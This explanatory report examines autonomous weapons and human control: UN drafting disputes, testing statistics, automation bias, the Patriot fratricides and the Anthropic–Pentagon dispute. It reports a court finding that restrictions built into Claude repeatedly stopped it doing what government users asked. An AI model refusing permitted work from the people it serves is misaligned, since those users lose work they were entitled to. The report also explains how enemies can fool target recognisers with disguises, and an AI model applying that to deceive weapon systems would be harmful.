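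A more accurate gun does little to lengthen this time, which depends mostly on the missile's speed and the distance at which the radar picks it up. A person can still be useful when the object is slower. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second would take 72 seconds to cover the 18 kilometres, which leaves 57 seconds after the same deductions. The crew could let the gun fire automatically at very fast objects and require approval for slower ones, which are also more likely to have civilians on board.

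Singapore is therefore right that nobody can usefully review each shot in a mass attack. But the "operation of the system" may last much longer than an engagement. A ship might leave its gun in automatic mode for six hours, and if a rescue helicopter takes off nearby in the third hour, the crew has time to switch the gun off. Requiring that people be able to intervene is practical over those six hours but not in the last seconds of each engagement. Much of the dispute over the Irish wording arose because it did not distinguish the two cases.

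### A munition that searches for 40 minutes

Suppose an army launches a munition at noon to search ten square kilometres of farmland for a mobile radar. It can search for 40 minutes, 80 times as long as the missile's flight. Drone pictures taken just before launch show no civilians in the area. At 12:25 a bus full of displaced people stops beside the barn where the radar is hidden. At 12:30 the radar starts transmitting, and the munition dives at it.

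Anyone who sees the bus arrive has about five minutes to call off the attack. That is plenty of time if somebody is watching, the radio link works and the munition responds to an abort command. If the bus had arrived three seconds before impact, it would have been too late to intervene even with a working link, as Finland's point about the moment of no return implies. A duty to keep the ability to intervene can save only people who arrive early enough for someone to act, but during a 40-minute search that could be most of those who turn up.

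An army without a dependable link could shorten the search instead. Suppose groups of civilians enter the area at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one group arrives during a flight of *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/120), which is about 28 per cent for 40 minutes and 4 per cent for 5 minutes. Eight 5-minute flights would provide the same search time as one 40-minute flight. Civilians might still arrive during one of them, but the commander could look again before each launch, so each judgement would have to remain valid for only 5 minutes. Norway gave a similar reason for limiting the number of engagements a weapon may carry out before someone reauthorises it. But the army may use more munitions and give the radar time to move between flights.

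The drafts and proposals would require different things of the ship's crew and the army.

| Wording | Missile arriving in 30 seconds | Munition searching for 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | The crew can switch the gun off, or the gun can shut itself down | A recall link or a self-destruct timer, and a user who can anticipate and limit the effects |
| July 2026 draft | Human judgement and control, but no approval of each shot | The same, with limits on the operation and a means of deactivating the munition |
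| Chair, 1 September | A person determines in advance that automatic fire will be lawful | A determination at launch could be enough, apart from the separate measure on deactivation |
| Ireland | Read literally, an ability to act even in the last seconds | Someone must be able to call off the attack |
| Norway | An ability to switch the gun off if circumstances change | Someone must be able to call off the attack once the law requires a new judgement |
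| Israel | Lawful use, with no particular means of intervening | The same, so limits set before launch could be enough |
| United States | Intervention only where feasible, so probably none during an engagement | Intervention where feasible and where the rules on attack require it |

Nearly all the proposals allow automatic fire in the missile case, but they differ on the munition. Under Israel's wording, the army could answer for the deaths on the bus by showing that its assessment at noon was reasonable. Under Norway's, it would also have to explain why nobody could act on what had changed by 12:25.

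The American wording could lead to either result because it did not specify when to judge whether cancelling an attack is feasible. If the test applies after launch, an army that bought munitions without receivers can never feasibly cancel, and it has escaped the duty through a purchasing decision. The duty is much stronger if the test applies at the design stage, when a receiver might have added little to the price. A defender of the wording could reply that a commander must in any case choose a weapon that keeps civilian harm low, but that helps only if the army owns another suitable weapon.

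Norway's wording fits the two cases best because it lets the ship defend itself while requiring the army to consider 40 minutes of new information. But if an enemy jammed the link at 12:20, the operator could no longer act, so the munition would also have to abort on losing contact, as in the attack on the town.

### What the group adopted

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised report and left the paragraphs on law, control, context and measures for informal talks that evening, according to the United Nations. He had already removed a paragraph against making or acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken existing duties. Switzerland called what remained the minimum needed to move forward. The group adopted its final report on 4 September.

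The final text became public on 14 September, and Hankyoreh 21 compared it with the June draft. The United States and others had succeeded in removing "human control". The final text also omitted the limit on the number of engagements, which Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC had asked to keep, and the clause that barred a weapon from substantially changing its targets or mission unless a person made or authorised the change. A United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of a clause on mission parameters only hours before the adoption.

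China opposed the mission clause because it might imply constant human control throughout an operation. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, since a system might lawfully update itself within limits set in advance. Belgium wanted a tighter clause that required approval from a person operating the system, because under the chair's wording a weapon could ask someone at the manufacturer to approve a new mission. Without the clause, the report no longer addresses the case of a munition that fails to find its target radar and widens its search on its own to the next village.

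The group also dropped the prohibition on using these weapons when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. That prohibition was the strongest basis in the drafts for objecting to a 40-minute search that nobody could interrupt. According to Hankyoreh 21, Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require users to foresee the weapon's own effects. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria saw no problem with the clause because it had long been in the text without objection and, in Austria's view, fully reflected existing law.

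The Israeli and American reasons are hard to reconcile. The United States held that the clause only repeated the law, which would mean that the law already requires users to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. Israel's position implies that the law does not require this and that the clause would have added to it. By deleting the clause, the group avoided deciding which of them was right.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the review conference in November did not agree to start those negotiations. The report itself creates no new legal duties, so whether the army must be able to recall its munition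 at 12:25 still depends on how its government reads the existing rules on precautions.

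## What would show that a weapon is reliable enough for less human involvement

An army that launches a munition it cannot recall has to rely on the munition to recognise its target. Governments that would allow less human involvement as weapons improve therefore need a way to tell when a weapon is reliable enough.

Engineers already grade the maturity of technology on NASA's nine-point scale of "technology readiness levels", from a basic scientific principle at level 1 to a system that has worked in real missions at level 9. A high level means that a system can work, but doesn't indicate how often it fails. For decisions about human involvement, maturity has to mean how well tests show a system performs in the conditions it will face.

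A claim that a weapon is reliable can be specific enough for someone else to check. For example, an army might claim with 95 per cent confidence that, in open farmland by day, its munition running the current software attacks a civilian vehicle in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. It would need separate figures for other failures, such as overlooking an enemy radar or ignoring an abort command. The first wastes a flight and the second may kill people, so a single score for "accuracy" would hide how serious the failures were.

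### Tests and legal reviews

Armed forces usually test a weapon in two stages. During development, engineers test it on a range to see whether it meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in conditions as close to combat as safety and money allow. In the United States, each armed service runs its own operational tests. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, approves the test plans for major programmes and gives an independent opinion on the results.

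The legal review that Additional Protocol I requires depends on these tests. Lawyers cannot determine whether a weapon can distinguish tanks from tractors without knowing how often it confuses them. But the treaty sets no method or acceptable error rate, and states don't have to publish their findings. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper by the advocacy group Article 36, considered whether states could strengthen these reviews to also check for meaningful human control.

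Autonomous weapons make both processes harder because they take over work that soldiers used to do, such as telling an enemy soldier from a farmer. Rifle tests don't have to cover that ability.

### How many clean trials it takes

If a weapon fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean record therefore makes a large *p* unlikely, but it can't prove that *p* is zero. The usual upper limit on *p*, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value that would give a clean record a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

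A weapon that works in all 100 demonstrations could still have a failure rate of 3 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 in all if one fails.

If a test requires 3,000 trials without a failure, a weapon that only just meets a standard of 1 failure in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 74 per cent chance. To be confident of passing, a manufacturer has to build a weapon much more reliable than the standard requires.

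Firing enough real weapons to establish a failure rate is expensive. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $1 million, according to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by Mary Cummings, the engineer who tested the Tomahawk interface. Three thousand shots would cost about $3 billion. An army can save money by carrying the munition's sensor on an ordinary aircraft and recording what the munition would have attacked. It can also run millions of trials in a simulator, but those only establish the failure rate in the simulator.

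The trials must also be independent of one another and resemble the weapon's later use. If the army flies the weapon 3,000 times past the same ten lorries in one sunny week, it learns little about how the weapon handles other vehicles or other weather. A weapon that fails in fog might pass every flight and then fail repeatedly on the first foggy day of a war.

### One recogniser on two roads

Even a well-measured error rate does not determine how many of a weapon's attacks will be mistakes. Suppose a recognition system detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly identifies 1 per cent of civilian ones as military. An army uses it on two roads, each with 1,000 vehicles.

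| | Road near a town | Road near the front |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 10 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 990 | 900 |
| Military vehicles flagged (95%) | 9.5 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged (1%) | 9.9 | 9 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 49% | 91% |

Near the town, the recogniser classifies about 99 per cent of vehicles correctly, but slightly more than half of those it flags as military are civilian. This is because civilian vehicles are so common there that 1 per cent of them outnumber the military vehicles. The recogniser is the same on both roads, so any claim that it is mature has to specify the road.

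A better detection rate would hardly help. If the recogniser found every military vehicle near the town, the military share of flagged vehicles would rise only from 49 to 50 per cent. For that share to reach 91 per cent, as it does near the front, the recogniser would have to flag only about 0.09 per cent of civilian vehicles, one-eleventh of the original rate. Showing that it does so would require a test on about 3,300 civilian vehicles with no false alarms, by the 3/*n* rule.

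The table also shows that the recogniser flags about the same number of civilian vehicles on each road, 9.9 and 9. If the munition attacked everything it flagged, civilians would be in roughly equal danger in both places. But the attacker's grounds for believing that a given flagged vehicle is a military objective differ between the two roads. Near the town, the attacker has no good reason to believe this, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. Near the front, a 91 per cent chance that a flagged vehicle is military may still be too low when a person could look at each vehicle before the strike.

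A commander can improve these odds without changing the software by closing the road to civilian traffic or searching only a military convoy's route, so that a smaller share of the vehicles are civilian. But the army must know the mix of vehicles, which can change within hours in wartime. If refugees start using the road near the front, the recogniser's identifications become less reliable even though its test results stay the same.

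### Why learned recognition is harder to certify

Engineers can list every radar signature stored in a munition like the Harpy and check what each one would match. They can't do this with a system that has learned to recognise targets from photographs, because its rule is spread over millions of numbers set by training. They have to test it on examples and infer how it will behave, and those examples may differ from the conditions in combat.

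Cummings illustrates this with an experiment in which researchers showed a deep-learning system computer-generated images of a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine. The system recognised the vehicles in normal poses but misidentified them when they were tipped over or turned at odd angles. Drivers rarely see a bus lying on its side, but Cummings points out that such sights are typical of a battlefield. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2019, and today's best systems may handle those images easily, but it is still hard to predict which other unfamiliar scenes they will misidentify.

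An enemy will look for scenes that the weapon misreads. The 3/*n* rule holds only if future encounters resemble the trials, but an enemy who finds a paint pattern that makes a tank look like a bus will put it on every tank. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could then approach 100 per cent within a week, although the weapon has not changed. An enemy that wanted to discredit the army might also trick the recogniser into attacking civilian vehicles. Researchers have already deceived systems that read street signs and recognise faces. Armies have always used decoys and camouflage against human observers, but a trick that works on one copy of a program works on every copy.

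The army will want to respond by updating the software, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Retraining a recogniser to handle the new paint can also change how it classifies unrelated objects. Strictly, the army has to start counting failure-free trials from zero again. Engineers can run the new version on recordings from the old trials, which costs little and catches many mistakes, but they won't find failures that appear only in situations nobody recorded. An army that updates its software every month cannot carry out 3,000 new field trials each time. If it stops updating the software, its test results stay valid for the old conditions, but the enemy keeps changing those conditions.

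Older defensive guns have less of this problem because they select targets by speed and approach, which an enemy cannot easily disguise. The evidence for letting weapons act alone is therefore strongest where a crude rule is enough, and weakest in the crowded places where learned recognition would be most useful.

### The Pentagon's test office

Outsiders can see little of the evidence, and in the United States they can now see even less. In May 2025 a US Department of Defense memo by Hegseth, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cut the testing office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, down from the 94 people reported in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a USNI News report that the office's budget was cut by 80 per cent.

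Hegseth said he made the cuts because an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Sources quoted in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) linked the decision partly to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile-defence system. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions without making weapons less safe, since the armed services would still do the testing.

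A year later, a government watchdog was more worried. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports its finding that staff cuts meant weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, among other things. A commander can work around a known weakness, such as poor performance in fog, but not one that nobody has recorded. In August 2026, the Pentagon also ended its public reports on weapons testing, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

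These changes affect every kind of weapon, and none of them shows that a particular autonomous weapon is unreliable. The services may hold good classified data. Until the end of 2029, the law also requires a yearly report to Congress's defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so Congress knows more than the public. But foreign governments and citizens who are asked to accept less human involvement because of test results have less independent evidence to judge by than they had in 2024.

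### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, an AI supplier, argued publicly that its technology was not ready. Since 2024, American defence agencies had used Claude, its large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions and carry out tasks). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

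Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that the weapons would need guardrails that did not yet exist. He said that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

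Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied wanting to use AI for weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said on a podcast that the military was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. His examples included a laser that shoots down drones approaching a base where soldiers are asleep, and a response to a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to act. He argued that an automatic counterattack on the missile would carry little risk because it would take place in space against an attacking object.

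Both examples resemble the ship's gun, with few civilians nearby and a target that can be identified by its approach. They are good reasons to reject a claim that no weapon should fire by itself, but they do not show that an AI model could safely choose targets in a town. Amodei's statement, by contrast, is too general. It treats fully autonomous weapons as one category and gives no error rate, setting or test result that would change the company's position.

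By Michael's account, the two sides came closer than their public statements suggest. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that he refused to rely on exceptions because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. Exceptions for particular settings would fit the evidence better than blanket permission or blanket refusal, since reliability varies with the setting. But a supplier's contract is a weak way to impose them. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy there, and Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

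"Reliable" also had two meanings in this dispute. Amodei worried that the model would make mistakes, while Michael wanted a supplier that would not withdraw its help during an operation. A weapon can fail in either way, but testing can measure only the model's mistakes.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which cuts it off from defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. On 25 September a federal appeals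 court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

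The litigation is about how the government treated a supplier, not whether Claude could safely run a weapon. The safety question may still be hypothetical. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model (one of the most advanced models) in an autonomous weapon, and that Congress had passed no law on how reliable such models must be.

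### Certification instead of control

In the Technology and Society essay, Cummings, who flew fighters for the US Navy before becoming an engineer, argues that human control at the moment of attack is often worth little because the person is stressed, short of time and badly informed. She proposes that states instead demand "meaningful human certification" before anyone uses the weapon, a rule that would make reliability decisive.

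Two accidents in which people had direct control of the weapons support her case. In 1994 American F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 contributing human errors. In 1999 an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but intelligence staff had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps.

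Certification would have two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and states the conditions under which it stays legitimate. At the design layer, the makers and the military must show that the weapon can identify and engage that kind of target better than people could in similar circumstances, while responding to unexpected events and obeying the rules of engagement. They must also show that it resists hacking. Cummings would end the legal protection that American manufacturers have when their weapons cause accidents, and would use international standards to set the criteria.

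Cummings thinks the Tomahawk is already reliable enough for less human involvement against fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges. For moving targets, she thinks a weapon would have to be significantly better than people. No system based on machine learning met that standard in 2019, so she wanted people to keep identifying such targets. If a weapon ever did meet it, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it. She ends the version of her argument in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) by calling meaningful human control "an illusory concept".

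The proposal is strict because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to field the weapon. It is also more exact than a requirement for "appropriate" control, because a weapon's performance can be measured against people's. If pilots misidentify 1 vehicle in 100, about 300 trials on similar scenes with no misidentifications would show that a weapon does better.

Choosing which people to compare the weapon with is difficult, however. A fighter pilot with seconds to decide makes more mistakes than a drone crew that has watched a building for an hour, so a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the pilot may still make more than the crew. An army could make its weapon easier to certify by comparing it with tired or poorly equipped people. The fair comparison is with the best arrangement the army could feasibly use, which may well be a person and a machine working together.

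Cummings also admits that engineers do not know how to test learning systems for all the errors they might make. Until they do, a strict certifier would have to refuse most weapons that use learned recognition against moving targets, and a lenient one would approve them on evidence that an enemy could invalidate. The embassy bombing is also an awkward example for her, because people with time to think, the kind of control she trusts most, reviewed the target and failed to catch the mistake. She answers that responsibility for such mistakes is at least clear.

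A certificate is also valid only for the conditions in which the weapon was tested. Before each launch, somebody must decide whether the traffic, weather and enemy tricks on the road match those in the trials. That person needs to know what the tests covered and have recent information about the place. If conditions differ, they may have to refuse to use a weapon that has passed every test.

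## Whether human checking still works as machines improve

A person who decides whether conditions on a road match those in which a weapon was tested, or whether to call off a munition in flight, is useful only if they notice when something is wrong. With a good weapon, problems are rare. Psychologists have spent decades studying people who monitor machines, and have found that people tend to get worse at catching a machine's errors as the errors become rarer.

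### Why supervisors lose their edge

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control rooms of industrial plants, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, often including emergencies, the hardest part of the job. Operators had learned to handle emergencies by running the plant every day, and automation took that practice away. Someone who has only watched a machine for years may no longer be able to do its work, but will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely.

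Supervisors also lose track of what is going on. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor who suddenly has to step in has no time for that. Even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

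Even a fully alert supervisor cannot check each of a computer's decisions in real time, because engineers install the computer to decide faster and better than a person. The supervisor can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge called the supervisor's job "an impossible task" and concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may need the most operator training. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that machines had become faster and more reliable but that the problems persisted.

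### What the experiments found

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target, as a baggage screener does. People missed about 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the usual explanation, that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an even larger effect in a game where players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

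People catch many of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer, which suggests that they respond too quickly. An operator who has approved a strike may not be able to reverse the decision.

A machine that helps with the search can make people less attentive still. Psychologists call this automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep an aircraft on course while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six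 events and gave wrong advice on six others. The students knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice 3.92 times out of six on average. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing about 82 per cent when the true figure was 94, but relied on it anyway, perhaps because the joystick kept them busy.

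Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They handled about 11 more events correctly among the 88 where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer among the 12 where it was wrong. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A commander should refuse it if the 11 were enemy radars found and the 6 were buses struck.

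Few experiments have used military tasks. One that did, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. (Horowitz is the former official who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive.) Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, those with a middling background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Reliance on AI seems to increase with a little knowledge of it and then decrease with more. The advice was as likely to be right as wrong, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

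Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets also answered 77 per cent of practice rounds correctly, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who were barely better than chance. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

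Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. They say the AI had contradicted the person's first answer in these trials. But the 516 trials they count for cadets are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure may include people who kept an answer the AI agreed with.

The cadets' result is encouraging, but it comes from a short test in which the AI was wrong about half the time. Someone who resists bad advice in that test may still miss a mistake that appears once in a thousand recommendations, after months of good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people more often fail to catch an aid's mistakes when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

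### The Patriot in 2003

One wartime example is the Patriot, an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of the system by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on it in the late 1970s. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, which the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another, and when the army fielded it in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

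That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because there was too little time for a person to control each engagement. The army came home very confident in the system, and then staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but could not persuade the people responsible.

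In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The system sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no response. The crew had about a minute to decide. A second lieutenant, aged 22 and fresh out of training, made the decision to fire, and both airmen were killed. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes a British finding that the army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

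Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The officer had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires as soon as a launcher is ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

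These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign. An army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the shot. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what the army trained them to do and probably did not know they had fired at an F-18.

The technology also contributed to the deaths. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the British inquiry listed the condition of the Tornado's identification equipment as a factor. Better technology might have saved all three men, but human checks are meant to catch the technology's failures, and they did not do so on either occasion.

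Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". American rules had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, which in Hawley's experience could mean little more than having somebody at the console. Because the army had drilled its crews in set procedures, they coped with unusual situations as badly as the software did. After 2003 it taught crews to question the system's classifications. By 2017, however, it had not lengthened the training much, soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient, and similar incidents still happened in tests. Hawley does not oppose automation, and warns that a crew that trusts the system too little and holds it back is also a danger when many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

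### How the operator's job shrank

Bode and Watts argue that the Patriot is part of a wider pattern. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and found that as engineers automated more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. Their remaining job is small but extremely hard, because they have to judge within seconds, often from poor information, whether a complex machine has made a mistake. In January 2020, for example, the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 missile system had about ten seconds to interpret a radar contact. They fired at what turned out to be a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

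According to Bode and Watts, armed forces got used to such a small role through decades of practice, until a few seconds to veto an attack counted as appropriate control. Governments never openly decided that this was enough. Bode and Watts warn that this unspoken standard could undercut any stricter one that diplomats write in Geneva. They want a treaty to require operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, to know the situation around the target, and to be able to question the machine's choice as well as abort the attack. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" was not in control by this test.

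Their evidence is better on how the job changed than on whether the change led to more deaths. All four of their detailed case studies are of disasters, so they cannot show how often automatic fire saved a ship or a base, or how many errors crews made when they did more by hand. One of the four is arguably evidence against blaming automation. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. Bode and Watts write that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and that the crew, who had never used it in combat, misread some of what it showed them. On either account, the crew misjudged the aircraft despite having better information in front of them.

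### Fewer errors, but fewer catches

As a machine improves, people may catch a smaller share of its errors, but it also makes fewer. Suppose a machine identifies 1,000 targets and a person checks each one. The figures below are illustrative.

| Machine's error rate | Share of errors people catch | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
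| 5% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1% | 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 1% | No one checks | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If a machine makes 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 10 per cent and a person catches 80 of the 100 errors, 20 get through. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, attacks become safer even if the person catches only 2 of the 10 errors, because 8 get through. But attacks may become less safe before then if an error rate of 5 per cent is enough to make people relax and catch only half the errors, because 25 get through. With an error rate of *p* and a catch rate of *c*, the share of decisions that are uncaught errors is *p*(1 − *c*), so an improvement helps only if the machine's error rate falls by a larger factor than the share of errors people miss rises. Hawley uses "dangerous middle ground" for systems that still need human help but whose supervisors are badly placed to give it.

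The total also depends on how often the army uses the machine. If it trusts the 1 per cent machine enough to use it ten times as often, 80 errors get through, four times as many as at the start.

People also overrule machines that are right. If they reject 1 per cent of the 990 correct identifications, they add about 10 mistakes while catching 2 of the machine's. Most of the added mistakes would only spare a lawful target, but in missile defence one could let a missile sink the ship.

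### How each position uses the findings

Supporters of a fixed minimum of human control treat automation bias as a reason to define that minimum carefully. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) told the expert group that human control could become "performative" as weapons grow more autonomous. It wanted control to mean that a person understands the context and has the mental and physical capacity to question what the system does. That requirement is sensible, but the findings make it harder to meet. If even a capable, well-informed person stops noticing rare errors, requiring such a person in every attack protects civilians less than it appears to. The argument from responsibility is also weaker, because a supervisor may take the blame for an outcome they had little chance of preventing, as Hawley thought the battalion officer did.

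People who care only about lawful results draw a different conclusion. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that human control of AI is an illusion that distracts from other solutions, and that having a person in the loop sometimes works worse than having nobody there. Its examples include ship defences and swarms of hundreds of drones whose behaviour no person can follow. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* similarly notes that full automation is often best for rigid tasks with little chance of failure. The Phalanx's job in open sea is close to such a task.

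For other weapons, the table is only weak evidence for removing the person. With nobody checking, 10 errors get through instead of 8, so removing the check must bring a benefit that justifies two more wrongful strikes. The person also matters more when an enemy finds a disguise that fools the machine. If that raised the error rate from 1 to 30 per cent overnight, a crew that catches 20 per cent of errors would let 240 in 1,000 through, while one that still catches 80 per cent would let through 60. People would probably become more alert once they noticed the errors, but too late for the first victims. A practised crew therefore protects against sudden failures that do not appear in an ordinary month's error rates.

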